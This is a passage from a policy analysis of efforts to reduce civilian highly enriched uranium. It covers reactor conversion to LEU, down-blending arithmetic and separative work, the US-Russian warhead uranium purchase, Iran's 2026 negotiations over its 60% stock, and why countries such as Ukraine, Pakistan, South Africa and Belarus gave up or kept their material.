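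Officials told GAO that they had missed the target because of political problems and because new fuels for powerful European reactors were late. Many of the easier reactors had also converted already. GTRI completed 18 conversions from 2004 to 2008 and only nine from 2009 to 2014.

The programme also defines conversion generously, counting a reactor as converted once its operator has inserted a single LEU assembly, even if the rest of the core is HEU. The committee recommended that officials report conversions in progress separately from finished ones, and count a conversion as finished only when all the HEU had left the site. It also asked for figures on how much HEU remained at reactors and how much weapons-grade fuel suppliers were still shipping to them. These figures would measure progress better than a count of converted reactors, because a few powerful reactors use most of the HEU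 that civilian reactors consume each year. Converting BR2, for example, would reduce shipments more than converting dozens of reactors like Ghana's.

In 2009 the programme planned to finish by 2018. By 2014 it had expanded its list from 129 reactors to 200, partly by adding some that did defence work, and postponed the end date to 2035. The total rose by only 16 facilities between 2017 and 2025, to 111, or about two a year. Reaching 200 by 2035 would take about nine a year.

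### The proposal to stop at 45% on the way

In 2016 the National Academies committee counted 74 civilian research reactors that used HEU or planned to. It expected the American high-performance reactors to need another 15 to 20 years to convert, and most of them would keep using weapons-grade fuel until then. The committee therefore proposed that operators switch in the interim to silicide fuel, which already worked, at the lowest enrichment that suited their reactors.

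Silicide fuel with 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre contains about 2.2 grams of uranium-235 in that volume at 45% enrichment, more than twice as much as at 19.75%. From rough calculations, the committee found that all but one of the high-performance reactors in the United States and Europe could probably use such fuel at 45% or less without much harm to their work, and that some could go below 30%. It also recommended that the United States dilute the 20 tonnes of HEU it had set aside for research reactors to whatever enrichment the operators needed.

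Alan Kuperman, who had earlier questioned the protection standard for spent fuel, opposed the idea. He argued that operators would be reluctant to change fuels twice and that new reactors might be designed for the 45% material (Kramer, 2016, *Reactor conversions need time not more money*). He also thought the US Navy, which had just begun looking into LEU for its ships, would refuse to go below whatever enrichment level civilian reactors used.

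His first point is persuasive. Each change of fuel needs a new safety analysis, and the analysis for BR2 took about a decade. An operator that had just finished one would be reluctant to start another. But he was comparing the interim fuel with an LEU fuel that was expected fairly soon, and ten years later the American high-performance reactors still don't have it. Even if the interim step had taken five years, it would already have replaced weapons-grade fuel with material much less useful for a bomb, though still legally HEU.

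### The reactors still waiting in 2026

BR2 is the closest of the large reactors to converting. Its operator has asked the Belgian regulator to approve LEU fuel, hopes for a decision in 2027, and plans to start converting soon afterwards. The operator intends to use an improved silicide fuel with 5.3 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, so it does not need the molybdenum alloy.

Germany's FRM II, at the Technical University of Munich, is further behind. It started up in 2005 and is the only large civilian research reactor that a Western country has built for HEU since the American conversion programme began in 1978. In 1995 eight European countries wanted a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference to recommend against new civilian reactors that needed HEU. Germany resisted because it was planning FRM II, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

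In November 2026 the French company Framatome announced that it had made the first two full-size foil plates for FRM II. The plates contain depleted uranium, which has very little uranium-235, because they were made to test the manufacturing. Plates with LEU are due to go into a test reactor in 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). If those tests succeed, a regulator must still approve the fuel before FRM II can use it.

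The U.S. reactors still waiting to convert include three that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses, at MIT, the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Department of Energy runs the more demanding ones in Idaho and Tennessee. The notice for the NRC's June meeting, *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026), lists how to qualify and manufacture the new fuel among the topics. NNSA says the fuel is in its final demonstrations.

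Work on the alloy has progressed further in Japan, where Kyoto University converted one of the three cores in its critical assembly to silicide in 2024 and the other two to uranium-molybdenum in 2025. A South Korean institute made the alloy powder, and Framatome pressed it and enclosed it in aluminium. But fuel in a critical assembly hardly heats up, so the conversion provides little evidence of how the alloy will hold up in a powerful reactor.

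Kazakhstan, which gave up its submarine fuel in 1994, is still working to convert its IGR research reactor to low-enriched uranium (LEU). Its engineers have made trial fuel assemblies and graphite blocks with LEU, according to the National Nuclear Center's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026).

### Performance and price

Operators have mainly objected that LEU would make their reactors perform worse. Silicide fuel has largely resolved this problem for most reactors. The objection remains serious for high-performance reactors, which specialists define as those that no existing LEU fuel can convert without affecting performance. Argonne says BR2 will keep its key capabilities, and NNSA says the same of the Kyoto facility. Both organizations have an interest in saying so, and BR2 has not yet run on a full LEU core. Still, the operators of BR2 and FRM II are now working on the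 conversions themselves, which suggests they expect the new fuels to be good enough.

Cost may be harder to deal with. A factory line for the new fuel has large fixed costs, which the few reactors that use the fuel will have to share. The National Academies committee warned that if even one large customer stayed with HEU, the price could become prohibitive for the others. Nobody had a credible estimate of the price in 2016. In a rough comparison, one manufacturer assumed that the new process would waste as little material as the old one, an assumption the committee thought too optimistic.

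Governments can pay part of the cost. The United States offers some holders replacement LEU, and Bavaria is funding the work on FRM II with European support. Medical isotopes provide some evidence that subsidies help. Producers made molybdenum-99 by irradiating small pieces of HEU, called targets, which was cheaper than using LEU. Washington offered incentive payments to producers that avoided HEU, though Congress loosened the export law for some others in 2005 because it feared shortages. All the major producers have since switched to LEU, and the United States has stopped exporting HEU for this use, according to NNSA slides published by the NRC. But a university reactor has fewer ways to recover its costs than an isotope producer, which can pass some of them on to hospitals.

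### Russia's reactors and America's own

Russia had more than 40% of the HEU-fuelled civilian reactors that the National Academies committee identified in 2016. In 2014, GTRI officials had put Russia's share at about two thirds of roughly 100 foreign reactors and isotope facilities. Many of the Russian facilities are critical assemblies, whose fuel is barely radioactive and often plentiful. A sceptic could reasonably question how much Ghana's conversion matters when so many Russian reactors have not converted.

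The availability of suitable fuel is only a small part of the difficulty in converting Russia's reactors. The committee found that most of them could use LEU fuels that already existed or would soon be ready. The United States had been paying for the work, and one reactor, Argus in Moscow, converted in 2014. Then relations deteriorated, the two governments ended the programme, and Russia did not consider conversion important enough to continue at its own expense. Seven Russian reactors closed between 2009 and 2014, so closures did far more than conversions to reduce the number of Russian reactors using HEU.

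Outside Russia, nearly all the reactors that used Russian fuel have converted, and most of their HEU has gone back to Russia. This is a gain for each of those countries, but it does not make the sites in Russia safer.

The United States also continues to use HEU. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) reports that NNSA supplies it for submarines, aircraft carriers and some research reactors at home and abroad, and has enough enriched uranium to meet national security needs until the 2040s. Other governments can fairly ask why they should give up a fuel that the United States still uses. The National Academies committee raised a similar concern because no American civilian reactor had converted since 2009.

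The United States had a good reason to keep using highly enriched uranium (HEU) in some of its research reactors. By 2017 it had converted or closed every one that could use an existing low-enriched uranium fuel, so the rest had no replacement. The Navy's use of HEU is harder to defend on these grounds. Its fuel is under military guard, so the danger of theft is much lower than at a university, but a country that wants a reason to keep its own HEU can point to the Navy's.

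### Is uranium just under 20% safe enough?

Conversion programmes treat 19.75% enriched uranium as safe enough to leave with the holder. In June 2024 Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel, two of whom had long pressed for tighter control of research reactor fuel, challenged this in the journal *Science*. They argued that a large enough quantity of uranium enriched to nearly 20% could be usable in a weapon without further enrichment, and that some planned power reactors would need that much. They suggested limiting power reactor fuel to 10% or 12% enrichment, or protecting fuel above that limit as strictly as HEU. They also called for a new government review.

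High-assay LEU is the industry's term for uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%. For decades research reactors were almost the only users, and they needed little of it. Companies developing new types of power reactor want tonnes. The office that converts research reactors now helps to supply these companies, partly by diluting surplus HEU. In the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, NNSA expects to have made more than seven tonnes available by the end of fiscal 2027.

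Under the IAEA's protection guidelines, fresh uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% belongs in Category II if it contains 10 kg or more of uranium-235, according to GAO. No amount reaches Category I, which begins at 5 kg for HEU. A government can set stricter rules, but the guidelines recommend the same level of protection for several tonnes as for a store that just reaches the 10 kg threshold.

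Defenders of the 20% line can point out that it was always a compromise, because fuel of lower enrichment produces more plutonium. A lower limit would also be very hard for research reactors to meet. At 12% enrichment, a core designed for 93% fuel would need almost eight times as much uranium in the same space, and the industry has spent decades trying to fit in five times as much.

The critics aimed their proposal mainly at power reactors, so the two sides disagree more about those than about research reactors. Even if the critics are right, replacing 93% fuel with 19.75% fuel at BR2 would make a theft there far less dangerous. Their argument is stronger against the light protection governments allow for large stocks of LEU, because the 20% rule dates from 1954, when nobody was planning to ship such fuel to power stations by the tonne.

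## Dilution and consolidation inside the country

Changing a reactor's fuel does not remove the HEU already in the country. The holder may refuse to send that uranium abroad, or may have more of it than any other country would take. It can then down-blend the HEU, which means diluting it until it is LEU. It can also consolidate the HEU at fewer, better guarded sites instead of guarding every site, but the material is still HEU and needs guards.

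### How dilution works and how much uranium it takes

The uranium that engineers add to the HEU, called the blendstock, can be depleted uranium, natural uranium or LEU, according to GAO. Depleted uranium is the waste from enrichment plants and usually contains about 0.2% to 0.3% uranium-235. Engineers first put the HEU and the blendstock into the same chemical form. This can be uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, or uranyl nitrate, the form planned for the Sapphire uranium after its removal. They then mix the two and take samples to check the result.

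Mixing requires little more than tanks, pipes and care to avoid a chain reaction. Reversing it requires an enrichment plant.

Mixing neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the product contains exactly as much as the two ingredients did. That gives the mass of blendstock needed:

blendstock = HEU mass × (HEU enrichment − product enrichment) ÷ (product enrichment − blendstock enrichment)

Iran's stock makes a good example. Before the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235. Using it as the blendstock:

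- To reach 19.75%: 440.9 × (60 − 19.75) ÷ (19.75 − 0.711) = about 930 kg
- To reach 3.67%: 440.9 × (60 − 3.67) ÷ (3.67 − 0.711) = about 8,400 kg

The higher figure is the usual enrichment of LEU for research reactors. The lower one is the limit that Iran accepted in its 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers, and it is typical of fuel for power stations. Reaching the lower figure takes nine times as much blendstock, because each kilogram of natural uranium dilutes the mixture less when its enrichment is already low. Depleted uranium works slightly better: with blendstock at 0.3%, reaching 3.67% would take about 7,400 kg.

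### Why dilution stops a thief but only delays a state

The 60% stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's planning figure. A thief would have to take about 42 kg of the stock to get enough uranium-235 for one weapon. After dilution to 3.67%, the same amount of uranium-235 would be spread through about 680 kg of uranium, and the thief could not make a bomb from it without an enrichment plant.

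A state with an enrichment plant can enrich the diluted uranium again, because dilution removes none of the uranium-235. Adding natural uranium even increases the amount slightly, since it contains some uranium-235 too.

The standard measure of enrichment effort is separative work. Engineers assign each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) ÷ x)

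The work needed is the total value of the product and the waste minus the total value of the uranium fed in. The table applies this formula to Iran's stock, assuming enrichment to 90% and waste with the same share of uranium-235 as natural uranium.

| Starting stock | Total uranium | Uranium-235 in it | Work per kg of 90% product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiluted, 60% | 441 kg | 265 kg | 4.1 units |
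| Diluted to 19.75% | 1,373 kg | 271 kg | 15.7 units |
| Diluted to 3.67% | 8,834 kg | 324 kg | 52.4 units |

A plant that could bring the undiluted stock to weapons grade in one month would need nearly four months after dilution to 19.75%, and nearly thirteen after dilution to 3.67%. A state in a hurry would extract less of the uranium-235 and finish sooner, but it would still take longer with heavier dilution. The delay helps only if somebody notices what the plant is doing and can respond, so without inspectors, dilution offers little protection against a state.

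There is also a good case for diluting a stock this large to well below 20%. Dilution to 19.75% would leave Iran with well over a tonne of the kind of uranium that Kemp, Lyman and their colleagues thought might be usable in a weapon without further enrichment.

### Russia sells its warheads as fuel

Russia already had nuclear weapons and large enrichment plants, so the United States had little reason to worry that it would re-enrich diluted uranium. The danger was theft, which dilution addresses well. Most of the stock could not realistically be removed. Even in 2013, Russia had at least 617 tonnes of HEU, about 380 times what GTRI removed or disposed of worldwide during the Obama effort.

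In February 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from dismantled Soviet warheads and sell the diluted uranium to the United States over 20 years. Russian workers cut the metal weapon parts into shavings, converted the shavings into oxide and then into uranium hexafluoride, and mixed that with uranium enriched to about 1.5%. American monitors visited the plants. The HEU never left Russia, and American power companies used the diluted uranium as ordinary reactor fuel.

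The plants used 1.5% blendstock because the weapons uranium contained too much uranium-234, a lighter isotope that fuel buyers limit. They made the blendstock by enriching depleted uranium, which has very little uranium-234. If the HEU was about 90% enriched and the product about 4.5%, the formula gives:

500 × (90 − 4.5) ÷ (4.5 − 1.5) = 14,250 tonnes of blendstock

Adding the HEU itself gives about 14,750 tonnes of LEU, close to the roughly 14,500 tonnes Russia had delivered when the last shipment arrived in December 2013. For much of those two decades, the fuel supplied about a tenth of America's electricity.

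This was by far the largest reduction in bomb-usable uranium that any country has paid another to make. If Russia had kept the 500 tonnes, it would have had at least 1,100 tonnes in 2013, so the purchase eliminated nearly half of that stock. The 500 tonnes was enough for about 18,000 weapons by the IAEA's figure.

The deal worked on this scale because the product had a market. Russia earned about $17 billion, most of it ultimately from electricity customers, and its nuclear industry badly needed the money in the 1990s. Aid budgets could hardly have covered that. Russia also had a reason to keep selling through political quarrels, as long as the price suited it. When the deal expired, Russia chose not to extend it and went on selling newly enriched LEU instead.

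The purchase did much less for the places where theft was easiest. Its uranium came from the weapons complex, while Russian research institutes kept smaller civilian stocks that were often poorly guarded. In 1999 the US Department of Energy started a separate programme that paid institutes to send HEU they no longer needed to a Russian plant for dilution to just under 20% enrichment.

GAO reports that from April 2009 to December 2013, the department verified the down-blending of 4,900 kg of HEU in Russia, against a goal of 2,700 kg. That was less than 1% of Russia's remaining HEU, but about three times what GTRI removed or disposed of in the same period. Officials estimated that they had spent a little more than $70 million, or roughly $14,000 per kilogram. GTRI's removals and disposals cost about $330,000 per kilogram.

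The cost gap exaggerates the advantage of dilution. GTRI dealt with small amounts in many countries, and about two thirds of its material was spent fuel that needed heavy casks, whereas Russia already had plants that could dilute HEU. But dilution on site is probably much cheaper where a holder has a large stock of fresh HEU and the equipment to process it.

Few holders have both. According to GAO, GTRI helped dilute only 33 kg of HEU in Kazakhstan and 1.5 kg in Argentina in the same years. Holders with a few kilograms and no processing plant generally sent their HEU abroad.

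### Fewer buildings to guard

Consolidation reduces the number of places where a thief could succeed. Suppose an institute has HEU in ten buildings, and each has one chance in a thousand of losing a weapon's worth in a given year. The institute then has about one chance in a hundred. If it moves everything into one equally secure building, the chance falls to one in a thousand.

Consolidation has drawbacks. The uranium is exposed while trucks carry it between buildings. Once it is all in one building, a thief who gets in can take more, and an insider has access to the whole stock. The institute also saves little money unless it empties a building completely, because a building with enough uranium left for one weapon needs the same guards as before.

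Emptying buildings can save considerable money. Department of Energy officials estimated that the department spent about $33 million upgrading 32 Russian buildings during the Obama effort, or about $1 million each. Each building that Russia emptied would have avoided both the upgrade and later maintenance costs.

Russia nevertheless kept HEU and plutonium at more sites and in more buildings than any other country. The American programme persuaded some institutes to give up surplus uranium, but the Russian government never adopted a national plan to close storage sites. An institute director who gave up HEU also lost experiments, and often the budget and status that went with them. The United States could pay for the uranium but could not order anyone to give it up, and Americans were not allowed into many of the most sensitive buildings.

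The legal basis for the work also weakened. GAO reports that the umbrella agreement covering Nunn-Lugar assistance in Russia expired in June 2013, though joint security work continued under a 2003 agreement on nuclear environmental projects. Relations collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and that December Russian officials told the Americans that Russia would refuse most further help at its nuclear sites. The two countries could still cooperate on returning Soviet-supplied fuel from other countries.

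Dilution was more durable than the other work. The 4,900 kg stayed diluted after the Americans left, and Russia, with hundreds of tonnes of HEU to spare, had no reason to enrich it again. The alarms and cameras now depended entirely on Russian maintenance, which American officials could no longer check. Consolidation had barely begun at many sites, and no donor was left to press for it.

### Moving the BN-350 fuel across Kazakhstan

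Kazakhstan moved far more material than most removal operations did, and kept it inside the country. The material was spent fuel from the BN-350, a Soviet-built reactor at Aktau, on the Caspian coast, that generated electricity and desalinated seawater. The reactor closed in 1999, and its spent fuel was in a storage pool across the sea from Iran.

Some of the fuel had been out of the reactor for so long that its radiation no longer did much to deter theft. With American help, technicians sealed the fuel into steel canisters, mixing older assemblies with newer, more radioactive ones so that a thief could not pick out the safest ones to handle. This protection was temporary, because the newer fuel was also becoming less radioactive.

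Workers later loaded the canisters into casks designed for both transport and storage, so that nobody would have to unpack the fuel on arrival. Trains took the casks some 3,000 km to a guarded store at the former Semipalatinsk test site, which also contains Degelen Mountain. The 12 trips took about a year and ended in November 2010.

NNSA announced that the fuel contained enough material for 775 weapons. This matches the total of 400 weapons from 10,000 kg of HEU, at 25 kg each, and 375 from 3,000 kg of plutonium, at the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kg each. But the 25 kg figure counts only uranium-235, and the BN-350 ran on fuel far below weapons grade. The uranium was therefore enough for many fewer than 400 weapons, which made the plutonium the more serious danger.

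The transfer moved the fuel from a pool at an exposed coastal site in Aktau to casks at Semipalatinsk that are very hard to steal. The fuel is safer there, but the move did not make any of it less usable, Kazakhstan still has to guard it, and it has no final destination. By the rough 25-year rule for research reactor fuel, even the last assemblies out of the reactor would have stopped being self-protecting by about 2024, although the BN-350 was a different kind of reactor and its fuel may have stayed self-protecting for longer.

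### Iran in 2026: bargaining over the uranium

The argument over Iran's 60% enriched uranium also uses the terms "removal" and "down-blending", but it is wartime bargaining over what Iran intends to do with the uranium. In Kazakhstan and Russia, the donor and the holder both wanted to stop thieves. The United States wants to stop the Iranian government from using the uranium, and has bombed the sites where the government kept it.

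Iran had offered to dilute its enriched uranium before the United States and Israel went to war with it again on 28 February 2026. The day before the attack, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said on American television that Iran had agreed to blend the uranium "to the lowest level possible" and turn it into fuel. DeCamp (2026) reports this in *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended*, on Antiwar.com, a site that opposes the war. The minister called the fuel "irreversible", but a state with the right plants can carry out the extra chemical step needed before enriching it again.

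The United States had demanded that the uranium leave Iran, but by June it had accepted diluting it inside the country as the minimum. President Trump signed a memorandum of understanding in Versailles on 17 June, and President Pezeshkian signed it in Tehran the same day, according to Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). The two governments agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched stock, with the "minimum methodology to be down-blending on site" under IAEA supervision. They left the future of Iranian enrichment to a final deal, which they had 60 days to negotiate unless both agreed to an extension.

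The public wording came from American officials, who read the text to reporters over the telephone. CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S.* (2026) said that day that Iran had not officially released the text, and Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) warned that its transcript might be inexact. The signing is not in doubt, since Pezeshkian's own account on X showed both signatures. The reports also agree closely on the wording of the nuclear clause.

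The word "minimum" allowed both sides to claim success. One American official described the clause to reporters as a promise to "destroy the enriched stockpile", according to AFP's *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal* (2026). Dilution would not destroy the stockpile, and the published clause did not set a final enrichment level. Iran could have diluted the uranium only to 19.75% and still met the definition of LEU. Enriching it again from that level would take less than a third of the work needed from 3.67%. The clause also allowed removal if the two sides later agreed to it.

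They never got that far. American strikes resumed on 7 July, and Trump declared the ceasefire "over" the next day, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). Each government accused the other of breaking the agreement first. A week later neither had formally declared it void, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026).

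In October the American demands turned to Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Vice President JD Vance said that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its capacity, though *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) notes that it was unclear exactly what he meant. The demand makes technical sense because Iran would take longer to undo any dilution if it had fewer centrifuges, and if it had none, the government could make little more use of diluted uranium than a thief could.

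Nobody outside Iran knows how much enrichment capacity the country still has. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But the day before the bombing began, Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. The IAEA told member states in November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

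On 11 November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told a Lebanese television channel that not "a single atom" of Iran's enriched uranium would go abroad and that Moscow already knew of the decision, RFE/RL reported. Russia had been the most likely destination, and Iran had sent it about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in December 2015 under the earlier nuclear agreement. Rezaei also said that Iran was not negotiating with Washington, according to Reuters' *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country* (2026).

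His refusal is compatible with the June minimum, because diluted uranium would stay in Iran. That may make dilution the easier compromise if talks resume. But diluting the uranium on site would be harder than it sounds, because much of it is probably under the rubble of bombed sites. Iranian crews would have to dig it out, measure it and find working equipment to mix it. During this work, the uranium would be accessible and still enriched to 60%. Removal would involve the same digging, but the uranium would then leave the country.

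Either option also requires inspectors, and Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since June 2025. At a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). In the previous quarter, the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. Former officials interviewed in Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* said that the success of any inspections would depend on how much access Iran allowed.

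The inspectors would first have to establish how much uranium had survived. If Iran brought out 400 kg for dilution and said the bombs had scattered the rest, the missing 41 kg would contain nearly 25 kg of uranium-235, about one weapon's worth.

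## Consent: why holders give material up or refuse

Bombing Iran's nuclear sites did not remove the uranium from the country. Unless the United States sends troops to dig it up, the Iranian government has to agree to let it go. Any removal without force needs the consent of the government that controls the material, and that consent has to last until the shipment crosses the border. Guarding material in place also takes some cooperation, but a holder can accept new cameras and still keep the material.

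Other people in the country can block a removal too. In *The Hard Cases* (2008), Potter and Nurick examined why Ukraine and Belarus were keeping Soviet-supplied HEU. The largest Ukrainian stock was at a physics institute in Kharkiv, whose director was very reluctant to give it up. Several Ukrainians told them that the uranium gave the institute a special status, which made it harder for the government to cut off its electricity over unpaid bills. The uranium also attracted foreign money, including American money for better security. Paying to guard the uranium may therefore have given the institute another reason to keep it.

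### Pakistan and the supplier's right to its fuel

A supplier's contract can require the holder to return used fuel, but this requirement has limited value if the holder refuses.

In the 1960s the United States supplied highly enriched uranium for a research reactor near Islamabad. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *U.S. attempts to remove spent research reactor fuel from Pakistan* (2010) estimates that the reactor produced a few tens of kilograms of spent fuel. The operators switched to low-enriched uranium in 1990 and no longer needed the old fuel, and in 2007 Pakistan agreed in principle to let the United States take it.

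By May 2009 Pakistani officials had cancelled a visit by the technical experts who were to arrange the removal. NDTV's *Nuclear fuel memos expose wary dance with Pakistan* (2010), a New York Times article based on leaked American cables, attributes the cancellation to fear of publicity. One senior official warned that if the plan leaked, the local press would "portray it as the United States taking Pakistan's nuclear weapons." According to the article, the United States had kept the right to have the spent fuel returned. After the cables leaked, a Pakistani spokesman rejected that claim, saying "it's now our property and we will not return it" (Reuters' *Pakistan defends nuclear stance revealed by WikiLeaks* (2010)).

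Suppliers usually enforce a supply contract by threatening to stop supplying, but that threat has little force once a reactor no longer uses the supplier's HEU. Pakistan also had its own nuclear weapons programme, so it did not need this fuel to make a bomb. Its government seems to have worried more about press coverage than about losing the uranium.

Ukrainian officials disputed the supplier's claim to their country's HEU. They told Potter and Nurick that it had come from the Soviet Union, which no longer existed, and asked why Russia should have it. South Africa had made its weapons uranium itself, so no foreign supplier had any claim to it.

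### What a holder can gain

Holders are easiest to persuade when they have no use for the material. Kazakhstan's submarine fuel was surplus, and the United States also paid for it. A holder still using its HEU will probably want a replacement first, such as the new core that Ghana received. Others want help with a related problem. Yugoslavia would not release its fresh fuel until somebody promised to help with the decaying spent fuel beside it.

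Money and standing can also persuade holders to give up material, and what they are offered need not be nuclear. Ukrainian officials suggested long-term supplies of reactor fuel, relief from gas debts or a place in international fusion research. Belarus wanted to join the Zangger Committee, a group of states that coordinates controls on nuclear exports. Potter and Nurick thought the United States could drop its opposition to this without giving up much. They criticised the Department of Energy for treating these cases as technical problems, when a trade or energy concession would have to involve other departments and probably the president.

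Holders also have to believe a donor's promises. In 1998 Washington persuaded Ukraine to pull out of building Iran's Bushehr reactor and promised aid and investment for the Kharkiv region. Many people there thought the help fell far short of replacing the lost contracts and jobs. Scientists and officials kept bringing this up years later when the Americans asked for the uranium.

### Ukraine changes its mind

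In 2004 five Ukrainian government bodies reviewed the Kharkiv stock, which held up to 75 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, according to open sources. They considered sending it to Russia or the West, moving it to another Ukrainian site, and diluting it at home, but concluded that the country needed it.

The United States reportedly offered to spend $4 million on a critical assembly that would run on LEU. An institute staff member called the project a "fantasy" and argued that it would be little use unless it was part of a larger research programme. By then, hardly anyone at the institute was using the HEU, because the institute lacked money and most of the qualified scientists had retired. But some still hoped to resume the work, and others thought the uranium could win them a better offer.

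The United States made a better offer in 2010. On 6 April, Ukraine's security council approved the removal of all HEU, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine pledged to remove all HEU by 2012* (2010). President Yanukovych announced the pledge that month at President Obama's nuclear security summit in Washington. In return, the United States promised replacement LEU and a new facility at Kharkiv to produce neutrons for research and isotope production. The American Security Project's *Ukrainian Uranium* puts the facility's cost at $25 million, about six times the earlier offer.

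Ukraine's energy minister, Yuriy Boiko, also presented the deal as a way to save money: "Our partners will pick up the costs for transporting and reprocessing nuclear fuel" (Kyiv Post's *Ukraine gives up uranium but needs assistance*). Britain paid part of the cost.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2012) describes six shipments of HEU from Ukraine to Russia. The first, in May 2010, took 56 kg in spent fuel from Kyiv. Three more in late December took fresh HEU, with 25 kg from a university in Sevastopol, 16 kg from Kharkiv and 10 kg from Kyiv. The last 128 kg, more than half of the 234 kg total, had left by March 2012. The United States promised to have the Kharkiv facility fully working by 2014, so Ukraine, like Kazakhstan, gave up its uranium before it had received everything it was promised.

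Ukraine kept a small amount of highly enriched uranium (HEU) by agreement between the two governments, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Small amount of HEU remained in Ukraine* (2012). The announcement of a complete removal is compatible with this if the amount was below GTRI's threshold of 1 kg.

It is hard to tell what changed Ukraine's position. The offer was much larger, and the two presidents were now handling the matter themselves, as Potter and Nurick had recommended. But Yanukovych had also just taken office and wanted better relations with Moscow, which made it easier to send the uranium to Russia. The larger offer might have failed under his predecessor, whose government was quarrelling with Russia over gas.

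### After the invasion

All three places that had HEU in 2010 later came under Russian control or attack. Russia seized Crimea, including Sevastopol, in 2014. In February 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine, and its troops reached the outskirts of Kyiv and Kharkiv. Shelling damaged the new neutron facility in March.

Fortunately, the uranium had already been removed. Research reactors usually rely on police or soldiers from outside for protection, and in Kharkiv in 2022 those forces were fighting a war. Staff might have fled, and inspectors could not have checked the vault during the bombardment. If any uranium had gone missing, it might have taken months to find out.

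Hindsight is weaker evidence than this suggests, though, because nobody can show that a thief would have taken the uranium, or that Ukraine would have left it in Kharkiv as the danger grew. In 2008 GTRI itself favoured diluting the Kharkiv stock inside Ukraine. If Ukraine had agreed, dilution would have protected against theft in 2022 about as well as removal did, because a thief could not have made a bomb from the diluted uranium.

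The destination also matters. Removal took 25 kg of uranium out of Sevastopol shortly before Russia seized the city, but sent it to Russia. It therefore hardly kept the material from the invader, though the extra 25 kg made little military difference because Russia already had hundreds of tonnes.

Some Ukrainians would draw the opposite lesson, that their country should have kept anything that might have deterred an attack. Potter and Nurick found that many members of parliament already regretted giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on Ukrainian soil, and saw the HEU as an asset the country might need for its defence. The 75 kg at Kharkiv would have been enough for nearly three weapons by the IAEA's figure. But Ukraine would have had to break its treaty commitments and build the weapons before Russia noticed and attacked, so the uranium alone would probably not have deterred anyone. Still,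 a government that the United States asks for its HEU today may decide to keep it because of what happened to Ukraine.

### South Africa keeps its own uranium

South Africa has about 220 kg of HEU from the nuclear weapons that the apartheid government built and then dismantled. After the break-in at Pelindaba, the United States tried harder to persuade South Africa to give it up. The Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives* draws on private letters between the two countries' presidents and on interviews with both sides.

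In August 2011 Obama proposed to President Jacob Zuma that South Africa turn the uranium into harmless reactor fuel with American help. The two governments would announce the deal at the next nuclear security summit. Zuma replied that South Africa needed the material and could keep it secure. In 2013 Obama asked only for the HEU in some old reactor fuel that American officials considered lightly guarded, and offered 350 kg of fresh LEU fuel, worth $5 million, in exchange. Technical experts held talks, but Zuma never accepted.

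Yet in 2011 South Africa returned 6.3 kg of HEU in spent fuel that the United States had supplied, so it evidently did not object to removal as such. Foreign spent fuel is a nuisance to store, but South Africans had made the weapons uranium themselves and thought it valuable.

Waldo Stumpf, who ran South Africa's nuclear programme until 2001, asked, "Why would we give away a commercially valuable material?" South African producers had used some of the country's highly enriched uranium (HEU) to make medical isotopes, a business that earned $85 million a year. This argument had weakened by 2015 because the producers had learned to make the isotopes with low-enriched uranium. By American estimates, they were still using about 7.5 kg of HEU a year, and at that rate the stock would last almost 30 years. Officials also argued that someone might find a new commercial use for the HEU, but they could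 not name one.

Status seems to explain the refusal better. Some South Africans said the uranium gave their country the standing of Japan, which could build nuclear weapons but has none. Zuma turned down Obama's 2011 proposal even though it would have left South Africa with useful fuel, so the high enrichment itself probably mattered to him. Xolisa Mabhongo, a former ambassador to the IAEA, called the uranium "our property" and did not think any incentive would work.

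### Belarus and Libya withdraw their consent

In 2003 President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus reportedly called his country's HEU a national treasure that it would never give up. But in November 2010 about 85 kg left for Russia, which matches the amount of fuel from a disused mobile reactor that the two sides had been discussing since 2007. On 1 December Belarus promised to eliminate the rest before the 2012 summit. Potter (2010), in *Belarus Agrees to Remove All HEU*, called the agreement a major success for Obama and estimated that Belarus had more than 170 kg of fresh HEU fuel, about 40 kg of it enriched to as much as 90%.

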